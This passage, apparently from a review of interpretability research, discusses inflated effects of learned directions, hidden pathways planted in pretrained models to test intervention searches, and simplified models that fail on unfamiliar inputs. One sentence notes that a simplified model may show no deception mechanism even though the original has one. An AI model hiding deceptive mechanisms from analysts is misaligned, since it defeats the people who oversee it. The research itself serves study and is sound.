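Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to *w* · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. Copying along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. If Δ is (1, 0) and *w* is (1, 1), copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Copying along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* changes it by 1.21, and copying along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. If *w* is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. This has the same form as the MLP result in GPT-2.

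A search that rewards larger effects tends to find these directions. In one sentiment task, a learned direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as copying the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the search aimed to match the effect of copying the whole state instead of producing the largest possible effect. Across 14 models, this brought the effects of learned directions in the final state close to those of copying the whole state.

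By this standard, both directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 have inflated effects, by about 55 percentage points in the MLP and 17 in the residual stream. The effect of the diagonal in the toy network is not inflated, because it changes the output by 4, the same amount as the whole state. So a direction can pass this comparison and still play no part in the network's normal operation.

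### Planted pathways and weak directions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models to find out how easily a search goes wrong. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts but became active when an intervention pushed later activity outside its usual range. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them.

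When the model had to choose between "he" and "she", planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their usual range supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. When it had to choose verbs that agreed with their subjects, the share was below 8% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The search clearly uses a false pathway when one is easy to use. Checking whether the altered state still looked normal did not help, since the false successes in the "he" or "she" task tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

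In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions depended on units outside their usual range. When Liu and Chen tested this check for out-of-range units on the planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the false successes in which individual units left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of activities was abnormal. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against false pathways that rely on out-of-range units, but almost no evidence against those that rely only on abnormal combinations.

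They also tested whether weak directions can control the output. In unmodified Pythia-6.9B, they prevented the search from using the first principal component and the direction an ordinary search had found. The search still changed the answer in 24% to 33% of cases on average across three tasks, and none of its 2,232 successes relied on units outside their usual range. Excluding the first 32 components reduced the success rate to between 1% and 9%. Much of the usable information was therefore in the first 32 components, but not only in the first one or the best single direction.

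Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. When the search avoided the first component and the usual direction, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended on units outside their usual range. These may be natural examples of false pathways, but we can't switch them off to check because no one planted them.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A description of a network can be accurate on the inputs we've studied and still fail on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small transformers that predicted brackets. Each closing bracket had to match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The brackets came in 20 types and were nested up to ten deep in the training data. A sequence's structure was its order of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types, so "([])" and "{()}" have the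 same structure.

The second layer of these transformers finds the matching bracket by comparing queries with keys. The researchers identified the main directions of the keys and queries in 1,000 training sequences, then removed everything outside them. With only four directions, the simplified model nearly matched the original's predictions on new sequences with familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone using those four directions to explain the original would therefore have expected errors it didn't make.

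The main directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why these were not enough. The training sequences may lack some of the variation in the new ones, in which case the analysis could not have found the directions involved. Or the necessary features may be present in training but too weak to appear among the leading components, like the hard question in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues. Recomputing the directions on unfamiliar structures would help separate these explanations, because if four directions were then enough, the problem would have been the choice of data.

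Simplifying a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. Friedman and colleagues changed the second layer so that each token gave all its attention to the highest-scoring key. The simplified model matched the original closely except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

The researchers found similar gaps in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but more deeply nested Java showed no clear gap. The gaps were largest on tasks where the model had to use context precisely, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head to 16 directions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. These models were still small, and each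 test simplified only one part.

Simplifying several parts at once creates another problem, because each change alters the inputs to the next layer. In Salfati's experiments, a linear approximation of a layer initially had an R² of 0.94, but this fell to 0.60 after five layers were replaced in sequence. An approximation can therefore give later layers unfamiliar inputs, even when the text is of a familiar kind.

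More recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, asks how we can know that a simplified model has the same mechanisms as the original and doesn't merely reproduce its behaviour. For example, researchers may find no mechanism for deception in the simplified model even though the original has one. *Position* (2026) recommends explanations that predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour.

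Graph networks suit such a test because the same network can run on graphs of different sizes. The ten connections that computed shortest paths passed one by working on graphs much larger than those in training. For the belief-propagation network, an analyst could replace each message with the nearest point on its edge's path, then run the network with stronger evidence than it met in training. If the paths describe everything the network uses, the estimated means should hardly change. If the means changed little on familiar evidence but a lot on strong evidence, that would show that the network needs directions the original analysis treated as negligible.
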